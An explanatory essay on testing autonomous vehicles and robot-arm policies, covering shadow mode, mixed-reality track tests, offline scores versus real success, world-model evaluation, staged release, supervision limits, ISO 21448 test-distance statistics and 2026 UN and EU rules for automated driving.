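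Mcity, a test site in Michigan, already had a system for combining real and virtual vehicles when *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) described a field test there. A real vehicle interacted with virtual ones through radio messages, and the system synchronized their movements. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) extends this to several real and virtual vehicles in one shared space and uses it to test cooperation, from simply reporting positions to making joint decisions.

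The simulation and the real car must be precisely synchronised. If the simulation receives the car's position 50 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has already moved another 69 centimetres. When the virtual vehicles exist only as radio messages, the real car's cameras show an empty track, so the test covers planning and control but not whether the car would have recognised the other vehicles.

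Waabi's version changes the sensor readings instead. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes a truck that drives itself around a track while an onboard simulator alters its camera images and laser measurements within a few milliseconds. The simulator can add a traffic jam, a child running out from behind a parked car or a drunk driver approaching head-on, and the simulated people react to the truck. The truck's complete software, from perception to braking, then processes the altered readings.

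Urtasun compares this with ordinary track tests, where staff have to stage each scene like a film stunt, can't repeat it exactly and wouldn't send a person into the truck's path. Avoiding these limits is a real advantage. She also writes that Waabi can assess the truck's performance with perfect accuracy because it knows everything about the virtual world. That is true of what happened in the virtual world, but the company offers no figures on whether real drivers would have behaved like the virtual ones. Waabi had used the method for more than two years by July 2025, but Urtasun's account doesn't compare the truck's results on the track with its results on public roads.

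Mixed reality therefore answers half of the circularity objection. The policy acts, so engineers learn how the truck responds, but a model still simulates the people around it. Engineers could replace a few of these simulated people with volunteers in driving simulators, whose reactions to the truck would be human. However, the volunteers would know that they couldn't be hurt, and might well hold their lane against an oncoming truck for longer than they would on a real road.

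## Does shadow mode work for robots that handle objects?

Shadow mode can work for a robot arm when a person is already operating it by remote control, but engineers learn less from it than they do with a car. Until the hand touches something, they can compare the policy's plan with the recorded scene. After contact, the result depends on friction, weight and grip, and the log contains those only for the grasp the operator chose.

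Most of the evidence comes from a similar method, in which researchers run policies on recordings of people operating robots. How closely a policy's actions matched the people's was usually a poor guide to whether it could do the task.

### Someone must already be working through the robot

Shadow mode requires somebody or something else to do the job through the machine's own sensors and actuators while the policy computes what it would do. Cars meet this requirement because nearly every car on the road already has a driver, and the policy could do anything the driver does with the wheel and pedals.

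*Teleoperation*, in which a person moves a robot arm from a distance with hand controllers, meets this condition. The arm's cameras and joint sensors record the work, and a silent policy can receive the same readings.

Engineers can't test a robot arm's policy in shadow mode by running it on a video of a cook working by hand and comparing its commands with her movements. Her arms produce no joint readings for the policy, her five fingers can do things that a two-finger gripper can't, and a camera on her forehead moves differently from one on a robot's wrist. Engineers might still learn the order of the steps from the video.

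An older program can control the robot in place of the operator. If a warehouse arm already picks up parcels using hand-written rules, those rules can keep controlling it while a new policy runs in shadow mode.

Teleoperation has one advantage over driving. If the operator sees the scene only through the robot's cameras, she has little information that the policy lacks. When the two disagree, engineers can therefore rule out a common explanation, that the human saw something the policy couldn't. They lose this advantage if she stands next to the arm and looks at the table herself.

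The disadvantage is that a robot company has to pay an operator for each hour the policy runs in shadow mode, unless customers are already paying for remotely operated work. Carmakers avoid this expense because car owners drive for their own reasons.

### One mug, two grasps

An operator is clearing a table with a remote-controlled arm and lifts a mug of coffee by the handle. The policy running in shadow mode would have pinched the rim, with one finger inside the mug and one outside.

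If the mug and coffee have mass *m*, each finger presses with force *N*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, the rim grasp holds the weight only if

2 · *μ* · *N* ≥ *m* · *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a half-kilogram mug with a dry rim (*μ* = 0.5), each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If coffee has run down the side and *μ* is only 0.2, the figure is 12.3 newtons. A policy that pressed with 8 newtons would lift the dry mug and drop the wet one. Even if the grip held, the mug would hang from one side and might tilt far enough to spill.

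The log can't show whether a rim grasp would have caused a slip, tilt or spill, because the arm gripped only the handle. If the arm measures force, the log includes only the force on the handle.

The recording also stops being useful more suddenly than it does on a road. On the motorway, the real car and the imagined one drew apart over several seconds, and the driver behind needed a moment to react. The mug doesn't react to an approaching hand, so the recorded scene stays accurate until first contact, but it may be wrong a few hundredths of a second later. The recording shows the mug rising by its handle, but if the shadow policy had been acting, the mug might be hanging from its rim or lying on its side.

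### What engineers can check before contact

When a policy reaches for the wrong object, the mistake is visible early. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, includes a generated video in which a policy instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl moved the arm towards a banana, a more familiar object. In shadow mode, engineers could catch the same fault by checking whether the planned path ends at the object the operator picked up.

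They can also check whether the arm can reach the policy's target and whether its elbow would hit a shelf on the way, since the shelf is in the same place whichever path the arm takes.

Engineers can sometimes detect excessive force in shadow mode too. Many arms receive target positions rather than forces, and behave roughly like a spring when something blocks them. If the policy commands a point a distance *d* below the tabletop and the arm has stiffness *k*, the hand would press down with a force of about *k* · *d*. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target 3 centimetres below the tabletop, that is 30 newtons, about the weight of a three-kilogram bag. Besides the commanded target and the arm's stiffness, engineers need only the height of the table to calculate this.

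Shadow mode measures a policy's computing time as well on a robot that handles objects as it does in a car. Google DeepMind's policy outputs one second of movement at a time, in 50 steps. If the next 50 steps aren't ready when the current ones run out, the robot's hand may stop in mid-air or keep following an outdated plan.

### Choosing a policy by its error

Researchers usually score a policy on recordings by keeping some demonstrations out of training and measuring how far the policy's output is from what the operator did. They call the result *validation loss*. Engineers make much the same comparison in shadow mode, using a live operator instead of a recording.

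In simulation, researchers can run every version of a policy and check how well this score predicts success. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using policies trained on recordings of people teleoperating simulated arms. In one task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The best version succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. In a harder task, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

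The loss reached its lowest point early in training, and success kept rising long after the loss started getting worse. The "best" version has a slight advantage because Mandlekar and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, but luck can't explain a gap of more than 70 points. In a separate set of runs on the nut task, the last version of the policy, chosen without regard to loss, succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the version with the lowest loss.

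Action error was also a weak predictor of success in tests on real arms. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared six policies on three tasks: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The correlation between action error and real success averaged 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Results from SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, reached 0.92.

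The team built SIMPLER as an approximate copy of the laboratory. They replayed recorded commands on the simulated arm and adjusted its joints until it followed the same path as the real one. They also put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the simulated robot and drawer to the real ones.

Li and colleagues also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were. They compared each policy with those ranked on the wrong side of it and recorded the largest difference in real success rates. These differences averaged 37.5 percentage points with action error and 5.6 with SIMPLER. The tasks mostly involved rigid objects, which physics software simulates fairly well, so the result is weak evidence for tasks involving towels or coffee.

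*AutoEval* (2025) found that, on its tasks, policies with lower action error tended to perform worse on the real robot. SIMPLER, a simulation, predicted real performance better but was sometimes wrong. For example, a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink but often succeeded at the same task on the real robot.

### The arm that never moved

When a robot doesn't start its task, the failure can be almost invisible in a log, even though anyone in the room would notice it. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested 82 versions of four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm. Two of the kinds, SmolVLA and π0.5, start from large pretrained models. Cowling ran 930 real trials in which the arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket.

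For each kind of policy, training on more demonstrations lowered the action error and led to more successes, but the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Between kinds of policy, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was 0.90 across five training set-ups. The set-up with the lowest error in the study, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of its 110 trials.

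The arm never left its resting position in 96% of the Diffusion Policy trials and 47% of the SmolVLA trials. The recordings couldn't reveal this fault because the human operator had always moved the arm. A policy that held still even got a little credit, because each recording began with a short wait during which holding still was correct.

Cowling then cut the waiting period from the training recordings. In matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while its measured error got slightly worse. (The two error figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cut also removed easy frames from the test recordings.)

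The error predicted success much better in the SmolVLA trials where the arm moved, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be ideal). With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all trials and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only trials in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%.

Shadow mode would hide this fault in the same way. Once the operator starts the arm, the policy receives readings from a moving arm and may produce sensible commands for the rest of the job. Engineers could look for the fault by checking whether the policy's output would have moved the arm in the last second before the operator did. Cowling proposes a similar test on saved recordings but has not yet run it.

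Running a policy silently where the robot will work would help with one part of the problem, the difference in lighting between the recordings and the workplace. Cowling's trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and when he made the room brighter, Diffusion Policy moved the arm in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. A silent policy would receive images of the room as it is, including lighting that the saved demonstrations lack.

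These results come from one task, one arm and one laboratory, usually with ten trials per version. The comparison between kinds of policy is also uneven, because Cowling scored some over 24 steps into the future and others over as many as 100, and errors grow further into the future. Of the different kinds, he scored only SmolVLA and π0.5 over the same number of steps.

### Scoring only the grasp

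Averaging the error over a whole recording gives most of the weight to moments that hardly matter. An arm can carry a bottle across a table along many acceptable paths, but any path other than the operator's adds to the error. The grasp decides whether the attempt succeeds, but it lasts only a second or so, so it has little effect on the average.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI model watch each recording and mark the moments that needed precision, such as gripping or inserting an object, then scored only those moments. They also averaged overlapping plans, as the real controller does, and allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. Marking the important moments accounted for most of the improvement.

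The new score improved on the ordinary error most where that error was most misleading. When the team varied only the amount of training data, the ordinary error ranked five policies almost in reverse, and its correlation with their performance was +0.90. The new score's correlation was −0.70, and it identified the best policy.

Results on a real robot arm were mixed. In each of eight comparisons, the team ranked four policies on one task, either in new surroundings or with new objects. The new score ranked all four policies correctly in four comparisons, while the ordinary error did so in one. For unplugging a cable in new surroundings, both scores tended to rank worse policies above better ones.

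In two of the real tasks, different people recorded the training and test demonstrations, so a policy could lose points for not moving like the people in the test set. A company that runs a policy silently behind dozens of remote operators would have the same problem, and its scores might depend more on which operators were on shift than on how good the policy was.

A better score still treats the operator's grasp as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not observe dynamics" and can misjudge a policy that succeeds in a way no demonstration shows. If the policy would grip the mug by the rim, differently from the operator, its error will be large at the moment that counts most, even if the grip would have held.

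### World models and the moment of contact

To evaluate the policy beyond that moment, engineers can give the last image before the grasp to a world model, which generates video of the policy's own attempt. Several teams have compared such models with real trials.

Google DeepMind trained its video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings to generate what a robot's four cameras would show for a given series of arm positions. The team compared eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second attempt had succeeded, both in the video and on the real robot. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted too few successes. When the team tested one policy with different backgrounds or objects, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86.

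The generated videos also contained dangerous behaviour that would be hard to look for with a real robot. In one, the arm touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team used props to reproduce both behaviours on the real robot.

Contact was one of the main weaknesses, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

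*ViTacWorld* (2026) adds touch readings to the images. It compares 600 real attempts with 600 generated ones, covering three versions of a policy on four tasks. The correlation was again 0.86. The predicted success rate was off by 12 percentage points on average and was usually too low. For one version that was peeling a cucumber, it was off by 26 points. This accuracy may be good enough for choosing between two very different policies, but not for deciding whether a robot drops one mug in ten or one in five.

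Other models instead overestimate success. In tests of *ProWorld* (2026) on 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between success in the generated video and success on the real robot was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. But the line fitted to its results implied that a policy that always failed on the real robot would succeed about 18% of the time in the generated video. Adding recordings of failures to the training data lowered this to about 11%, which fits the suspicion that a model trained mostly on competent work will make bad actions look better than they are.

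The highest figure, a correlation of 0.98 across six policies, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). The world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, then generated a video of the predicted result, which GPT-5 judged. A shadow log doesn't contain that whole sequence, so the world model would have to generate, step by step, images accurate enough for the policy to respond to.

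A high correlation can also hide a world model's mistakes about why a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) ran the same policies in world models and in a reference environment, either an ordinary simulator or a real robot. In one example, moving a basket made the policy fail in the reference environment, but the world model still predicted success. In another, the policy failed when putting the object down, but the world model showed it failing while carrying the object, so an engineer who trusted that video would work on the wrong part of the policy.

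Scoring rules can also mix the policy's skill with the video's failures. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives a separate score to videos that break down when the robot first touches the object. It gives the next score up both when the policy almost completes the task and when the video breaks down after contact, though only almost completing the task is evidence of skill.

Robot developers have an alternative to shadow mode that carmakers lack. They can put a mug on a bench and let the policy try to grip the rim. *AutoEval* automates such tests with one program that detects success and another that resets the scene, and it reports cutting the human time for evaluation by more than 99%. A bench test doesn't reproduce the customer's kitchen, but it does involve real friction. For a task that is safe to fail, I would trust 50 such attempts more than any of the offline scores above.

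### Trains, ships and surgical robots

Whether shadow mode suits other machines depends on who operates them now and how soon the policy's actions would change what happens. The entries in the table below are inferred from how people operate these machines, not taken from trials.

| Machine | Who would keep control | What the log would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement delivery robot | A remote operator using its cameras | How pedestrians react to a different path |
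| Warehouse arm | A remote operator or an older program | Whether a different grasp would hold |
| Surgical robot | A surgeon at a console | How tissue responds to a different pull or cut |
| Train | The driver in the cab | Where the train would be after different braking |
| Ship | The crew on the bridge | How other ships respond over several minutes |

A surgical robot meets the same-body condition very well, because the surgeon already works through its cameras and instruments. But nearly everything important in surgery involves contact with tissue, so shadow mode would be better for checking whether the software recognises an artery than for judging how it would cut.

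Trains look more promising because they can't steer and other trains follow signals. An obstacle detector could run silently on ordinary services while the driver stays in charge. Two Dutch projects have published results, but their summaries describe automation that drove the train under supervision rather than running in shadow mode.

ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) describes trials between 2020 and 2022 in which a freight locomotive drove itself at up to 30 km/h, always with a driver on board who could intervene. Overhanging grass and low sun interfered with its obstacle detection. ProRail thought more data would solve this, but noted that the project had one locomotive while companies such as Tesla had thousands of systems collecting images. The software also determined the position of a track switch from a flag beside the track, whereas drivers are supposed to check the moving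 rail itself.

*D38.4* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes the later project, which used a converted passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede. From June to September 2025 the train completed 49 automated runs, with a safety driver on board and a remote centre in Utrecht as a fallback. It covered about 392 kilometres in less than ten hours of automated driving, mostly in daylight and in dry or slightly wet weather. The runs tested real braking and stopping, but a train meets few unexpected obstacles and little bad weather in ten hours. A detector running in shadow mode on trains already in service could record both without extra journeys.

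## What can shadow-mode evidence support when a system is about to be given control?

Shadow-mode evidence can help justify letting a system act for the first time under supervision. For a system that acts rarely, such as emergency braking, this evidence can support an estimate of how often the system would act unnecessarily. Shadow-mode evidence can't show how many accidents the system will cause or prevent, because that depends on what happens after the system acts. Developers therefore hand over control in stages and still need long drives in real traffic to support claims about overall safety.

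### Four stages from silent running to general use

A cautious release starts in shadow mode. Developers then let the system act while a person supervises, release it to a few vehicles or a small area, and finally release it to everyone else.

| Stage | Who acts | What engineers learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A human or an older system | Whether the software runs on time, recognises objects and would act needlessly | What happens once it acts |
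| Supervised operation | The new system, with a human ready to take over | How the machine and the people nearby respond | How it would do without the supervisor |
| Restricted release | The new system, in a few vehicles or on easy roads | How it performs in ordinary use | Rare accidents and harder roads |
| Wider release | The new system, wherever it is allowed | Accident rates, including rare kinds | How the next version will behave |

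Developers can combine shadow mode with supervised use. Li Auto's emergency brake, for example, went from running silently to braking in customers' cars, where the driver remains in charge.

Wang and colleagues at Li Auto describe the manual review of silent activations as a "safety gate". Such a review works best if engineers set the threshold for passing before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that hoped for one false activation and finds three can persuade itself that three was always acceptable.

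### What appears once the software acts

In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in position, so the policy's own control errors don't build up. Suppose the car is *e* metres from the line the policy wants to follow, and the policy steers back at a rate proportional to that distance. If the steering takes *d* seconds to respond, a simplified model is:

rate of change of *e*(*t*) = −*k* · *e*(*t* − *d*)

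where *k* sets how sharply the policy corrects. With *k* = 2 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car returns smoothly to its line. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it overshoots and swings from side to side before settling, and at 0.8 seconds each swing is larger than the last. All three cars could produce the same silent log, because the delay in the steering has no effect while the policy's commands go to a file. A test track would expose this fault, since it takes no traffic to produce it.

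Engineers have to let the policy drive in real traffic to learn how other people react to it. Once it has passed a few hundred delivery vans under supervision, they have recordings of oncoming drivers slowing down, flashing their lights or holding their speed. Some reactions take longer to develop. For example, people who meet the same cars every day may learn that the cars always give way, and start pulling out in front of them.

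Drivers may also behave differently once the system can act. Suppose an emergency brake would prevent 30% of crashes if people drove as before, but drivers who rely on it look away more and get into 20% more dangerous situations. Crashes then fall to 1.2 × 0.7 = 84% of their former level, a reduction of 16% instead of 30%. Shadow mode can't detect this effect, because drivers have no reason to rely on a brake that never acts. Li Auto's accident figures with braking enabled would include any such change.

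### A collision can't be rolled back

Web teams also release software in stages. They might send 1% of customers to a new version, watch the error rate, and return those customers to the old version within minutes if something goes wrong. If the new version charged some customers twice, the company refunds them.

A carmaker can send new software to 1% of its cars and withdraw it later. Suppose that 1% is 10,000 cars, each driven 30 km a day, and that the new version causes two serious collisions per million kilometres where the old one caused one. After ten days the cars have covered 3 million km and had six serious collisions on average, compared with three under the old version. But the old version would also have six or more in about one in twelve such periods, so the team can't yet be sure that the new version is worse. By then the new version has caused about three extra serious collisions,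 which withdrawing it can't undo.

Observing a system for longer after it is given control gives a clearer answer about its safety, but more people are injured in the meantime. Shadow mode helps because engineers can find and fix some faults without letting the system act, which leaves fewer to discover once it has control.

Engineers can also make failures less severe by restricting where the system drives. An impact at 30 km/h has a quarter of the energy of one at 60 km/h. But a good record on slow streets is weak evidence about a motorway, so engineers need new evidence each time they lift a restriction.

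### When the person only watches

In supervised operation, the policy drives while a person watches, so safety depends on the person's attention. DeKort objects that this assumes the vehicle has already learned to handle whatever happens, and that the observer can react fast enough when it hasn't. He calls it a myth that supervised driving is the best or only way to create a fully autonomous vehicle, and recommends simulation and systems engineering instead.

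Whether a person can react in time depends on the fault. A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. If the software suddenly steers so that the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², the car crosses the line after 0.9 seconds, before many people would have turned the wheel.

A failure to act can be harder to catch, because the supervisor has to decide whether the software is late or about to brake. At 50 km/h, a person who takes one second to react and then brakes hard at 8 m/s² stops in about 26 metres. If the software normally starts braking 30 metres from a pedestrian, a supervisor who waits for it to brake has only 0.3 seconds after that point to decide whether to intervene. If it normally starts at 45 metres, she has 1.4 seconds. Software that brakes early is therefore easier to supervise, as well as more comfortable.

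Developers can reply that they choose the supervisor and the road, and can limit what the software does. The research van EDGAR, for instance, restricts its software's steering, acceleration and braking on public roads. In the lane example, limiting acceleration to 0.5 m/s² would double the time before the car crossed the line to 1.8 seconds. But the same limit would also stop the software from swerving quickly around a child, so engineers can restrict it only so far.

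Warnings would help if the software could predict its own failures, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the *BATON* benchmark described earlier, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers at one false alarm per hour of driving.

On the developers' side, Tesla offers European regulators collision rates for cars that its system drives under supervision. Such rates measure the software and the supervisor together. If every dangerous error that the supervisor misses leads to a collision, then:

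collisions per km = dangerous errors per km × share that the supervisor misses

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km, and its alert supervisor misses one in a thousand of them. A second system makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 km, or once in 250 hours at an average of 40 km/h, but its supervisor has grown used to nothing happening and misses one in a hundred. With their supervisors, both systems have one collision per million kilometres. Without them, the first would have a collision every 1,000 km and the second every 10,000 km, and neither would be fit for release.

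So DeKort's objection is strong for sudden faults and long, uneventful drives, while the developers' reply is strongest for slow, limited systems with professional supervisors. A low collision rate under supervision does not show that the system can operate safely without supervision. To show that, developers also need a record of the takeovers and an estimate of what would have happened without each one.

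### What a correction adds to the log

Suppose the policy pulls out to pass the van and the woman takes over halfway past it. The log then contains camera images of the oncoming car from the middle of the road, and the steering and braking that got her back. Shadow mode would not have recorded either, because she would have stayed behind the van.

Like the examples DAgger collects, these come from situations the policy itself got into. But DAgger's expert supplies a correct action for every situation, while a supervisor supplies one only after she takes over, and the mistake usually comes before that. If the policy pulled out two seconds before she intervened, training on those two seconds as good driving would teach it to pull out again. Engineers have to find where the decision went wrong and work out what the policy should have done instead.

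Takeovers are also an imperfect record of the system's errors. A supervisor may take over because she is nervous or wants to turn somewhere else, and she may let a risky pass continue because it is going well.

Remote operators can correct robot arms in the same way. If a policy grips a mug by the rim and the mug begins to tilt, the log contains the force on the rim, the mug's movement and the operator's attempt to save it. Spilled coffee does little harm, so the operator can also let some attempts fail completely, which would be unsafe with a car heading for a pedestrian. These recordings contain the actual results of the policy's actions, so engineers don't need to simulate them.

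A policy that learns from these corrections will get into different situations from its predecessor. Engineers then have to repeat at least part of the testing, and for a formal safety demonstration they may have to restart the kilometre count from zero.

### From an acceptable rate to a test distance

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental examined how ISO 21448 arrives at such a distance. They distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system brings to society. Passing a hundred staged tests addresses the risk in a single scenario. To assess the average risk, engineers have traditionally used *field operational testing*, which means driving real vehicles over long distances in ordinary traffic.

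In the standard's emergency-braking example, the limit on unnecessary braking comes from traffic statistics. If all the vehicles in a country drive *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*

With invented figures of 600 billion km driven and 200,000 collisions, *B* is 3 million km per collision, so the brake may activate falsely at most once every 3 million km. This limit is conservative because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. Engineers can make it stricter with a safety factor, and can adjust for recorded rear-end collisions that followed justified braking.

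They then assume that false activations occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the test allows none at all, the required distance is

τ = −ln(α) · *B*

where α is the largest acceptable probability that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck.

| Confidence (1 − α) | Required distance without a false activation |
|---|---|
| 67%, as used in ISO 21448 | 3.3 million km |
| 95% | 9.0 million km |
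| 99% | 13.8 million km |

Engineers can plan a longer test that allows one false activation, which takes 14.2 million km at 95% confidence, but they have to choose this before the test starts. If they plan for no false activations and see one after 8 million km, they can't extend the test and keep the same confidence, because that gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass by luck.

Good systems can also fail the test. A brake with half the permitted rate of false activations would complete 9 million km without a false activation only 22% of the time, and a brake with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. Each failure may mean changing the software and starting a new test.

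Silent running could plausibly supply some of this distance for an emergency brake. Until the first activation, a silent brake receives almost the same sensor readings as an active one, so the two should start false activations at nearly the same rate. Ten million silent kilometres without a false activation would be enough to pass the invented test at 95% confidence. The cars would need the final sensors and software, and reviewers would need a reliable way to recognise a false activation. Betschinske and Peters note that recognising one is straightforward in simulation, where engineers can run a scene with and without the intervention, but more complex with open-loop replays of recorded drives.

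The argument doesn't extend to a policy that drives continuously, because such a policy can influence the situations it meets, as Putze and others point out in work cited by Betschinske and colleagues. A policy that follows other vehicles closely will face more emergencies than a cautious human's log contains, so the kilometres recorded in shadow mode don't represent those it would drive if it had control.

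### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues looked for methods that would reduce the distance without lowering the standard of proof, and assessed ten.

| Method | How it would save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the accepted harm | Allows for needless braking that hurts nobody | Overlooked links between the factors make the result wrong |
| Breaking down the hazardous behaviour | Counts frequent warning signs as well as rare failures | Figures from an older system may not fit the new one |
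| Redundancy | Tests independent parts separately | The parts may share a fault |
| Lower certainty | Accepts weaker proof | Without good reasons, this may amount to negligence |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the data as they arrive | Badly chosen settings let unacceptable systems pass |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge to the test data | Engineers have no standard way to express that knowledge |
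| High-yield routes | Drives where failures are likelier | Nobody has worked out how to correct for the unusual routes |
| Extreme value analysis | Estimates rare failures from near misses | The result depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual field testing | Replays old recordings through new software | No published method validates recordings for new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations on a track or in simulation | Researchers have no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

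For completeness, the list includes lowering the certainty, though Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who proposed it as a method. They also warn that changing the statistics may save less distance than it appears to. In the invented example, one common Bayesian starting assumption would cut the distance needed for 95% confidence from 9 million km to about 5.8 million by treating very low failure rates as more likely before the test begins. They recommend a neutral assumption, which restores the full distance.

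Sequential testing has a similar drawback. At 99% confidence, it can require less distance than the ordinary test's minimum only if engineers accept that a system good enough to meet the stricter target may fail the test about 92% of the time. Its main advantage is that engineers can continue the test after a failure instead of starting again.

Breaking down the accepted harm can reduce the required distance much more. Suppose someone is close behind in one in five false activations and can't avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases. If every collision counts as harm, only 2% of false activations cause harm, and the required distance falls from 9 million km to 180,000 km. A silent run could measure how often someone is close behind, provided the car has rear sensors. It couldn't measure how often the driver behind would fail to stop, because that driver never had to, so the largest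 reduction depends on a figure from another source.

The review doesn't use the term "shadow mode", but its closest equivalent is virtual field testing, in which engineers replay recorded sensor readings through new software without affecting the drive. Betschinske and colleagues accept this for software changes during development if engineers have validated the replay. But even a different camera position can change what the software detects, so a new set of sensors still requires a full drive. In 2021 the car supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but published no details of how it works. Running the software in shadow mode in cars that already have the final sensors would avoid the conversion.

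The method of dividing hazardous behaviour into steps also suits shadow-mode logs. An emergency braking system may often predict a collision that wouldn't happen, yet seldom brake because of it. Suppose it makes one such false prediction every 1,000 km, and one in 3,000 of these leads to braking. Engineers can estimate the first rate quickly, because 100,000 km would contain about 100 false predictions. But to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 3,000 leads to braking, they would need about 9,000 false predictions without any braking. That would take 9 million km, the same distance they would need to test the rate of false braking directly.

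One proposal is to get the missing predictions by running the current software on recordings from earlier cars. Engineers would then have to show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car, and they have no established method for doing so.

Extreme value analysis looks more promising. Åsljung and colleagues, cited in the review, used near misses to estimate collision rates. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and took far less driving than the ordinary test. Engineers could record how close a silent brake came to activating each time and use those records to estimate how often it would cross the threshold. However, the estimates are sensitive to the choice of measure, and they would miss faults that give no warning, because those faults produce no near misses.

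Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is free of "missing links or other substantial shortcomings", and that no alternative can fully replace field operational testing. They describe their ratings as subjective, but the reasons they give are specific enough to check. Continental funded the work, but a supplier that pays for long test drives would have gained from a finding that another method could replace them.

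For higher levels of automation, Weber and colleagues estimate that a statistical proof before launch would require billions of kilometres of driving, which no company could do. Simulation would have to supply much of the evidence, although engineers also have to validate the simulation.

In a Level 2 system the driver supervises constantly, while a Level 3 system drives itself under certain conditions and asks a person to take over when necessary. Betschinske and colleagues quote a line from a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the safety of automated driving, suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving on real roads as current Level 2 systems do, which is far less than the statistical calculation would require. The line is about test driving and gives no rate for replacing it with shadow-mode kilometres.

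### What regulators required in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, and their version became UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The United States, Canada and China voted for a parallel global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

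Under the draft rules, manufacturers will have to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", meet credibility criteria for their tests and keep monitoring the system in use, but they won't have to meet a long list of numerical targets. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the drafts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, monitoring and the *safety case*, the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly contrasts the draft's "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics.

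Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the expected forms of validation. Shadow mode doesn't fit neatly into these categories because it takes place on real roads but the system doesn't drive. A manufacturer using it would have to argue in the safety case what its shadow-mode data prove. An approval authority or a designated assessor, depending on the country, would then review the argument. The reviewer would need to know which software version ran, which sensors it used, how far it ran, how the manufacturer defined an error, and which moments the cars didn't save.

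Officials were still working out how to judge such evidence. A proposed introduction to the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that the guidance's examples aren't compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission listed "evidence generation" for safety cases among subjects needing further consideration, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

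The new UN rules don't cover systems that a driver has to supervise. Under a separate UN regulation on driver control assistance, available on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor the system. Making drivers responsible doesn't make them any quicker at taking over.

The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In their introduction, on EUR-Lex, the EU calls for criteria to assess manufacturers' validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains" (simulation software), and for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, widens the scope of the rules and aligns several definitions with the UN's. The emphasis on simulation makes sense because manufacturers produce that evidence themselves, and shadow-mode logs raise similar questions about how the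 company selected and classified the data.

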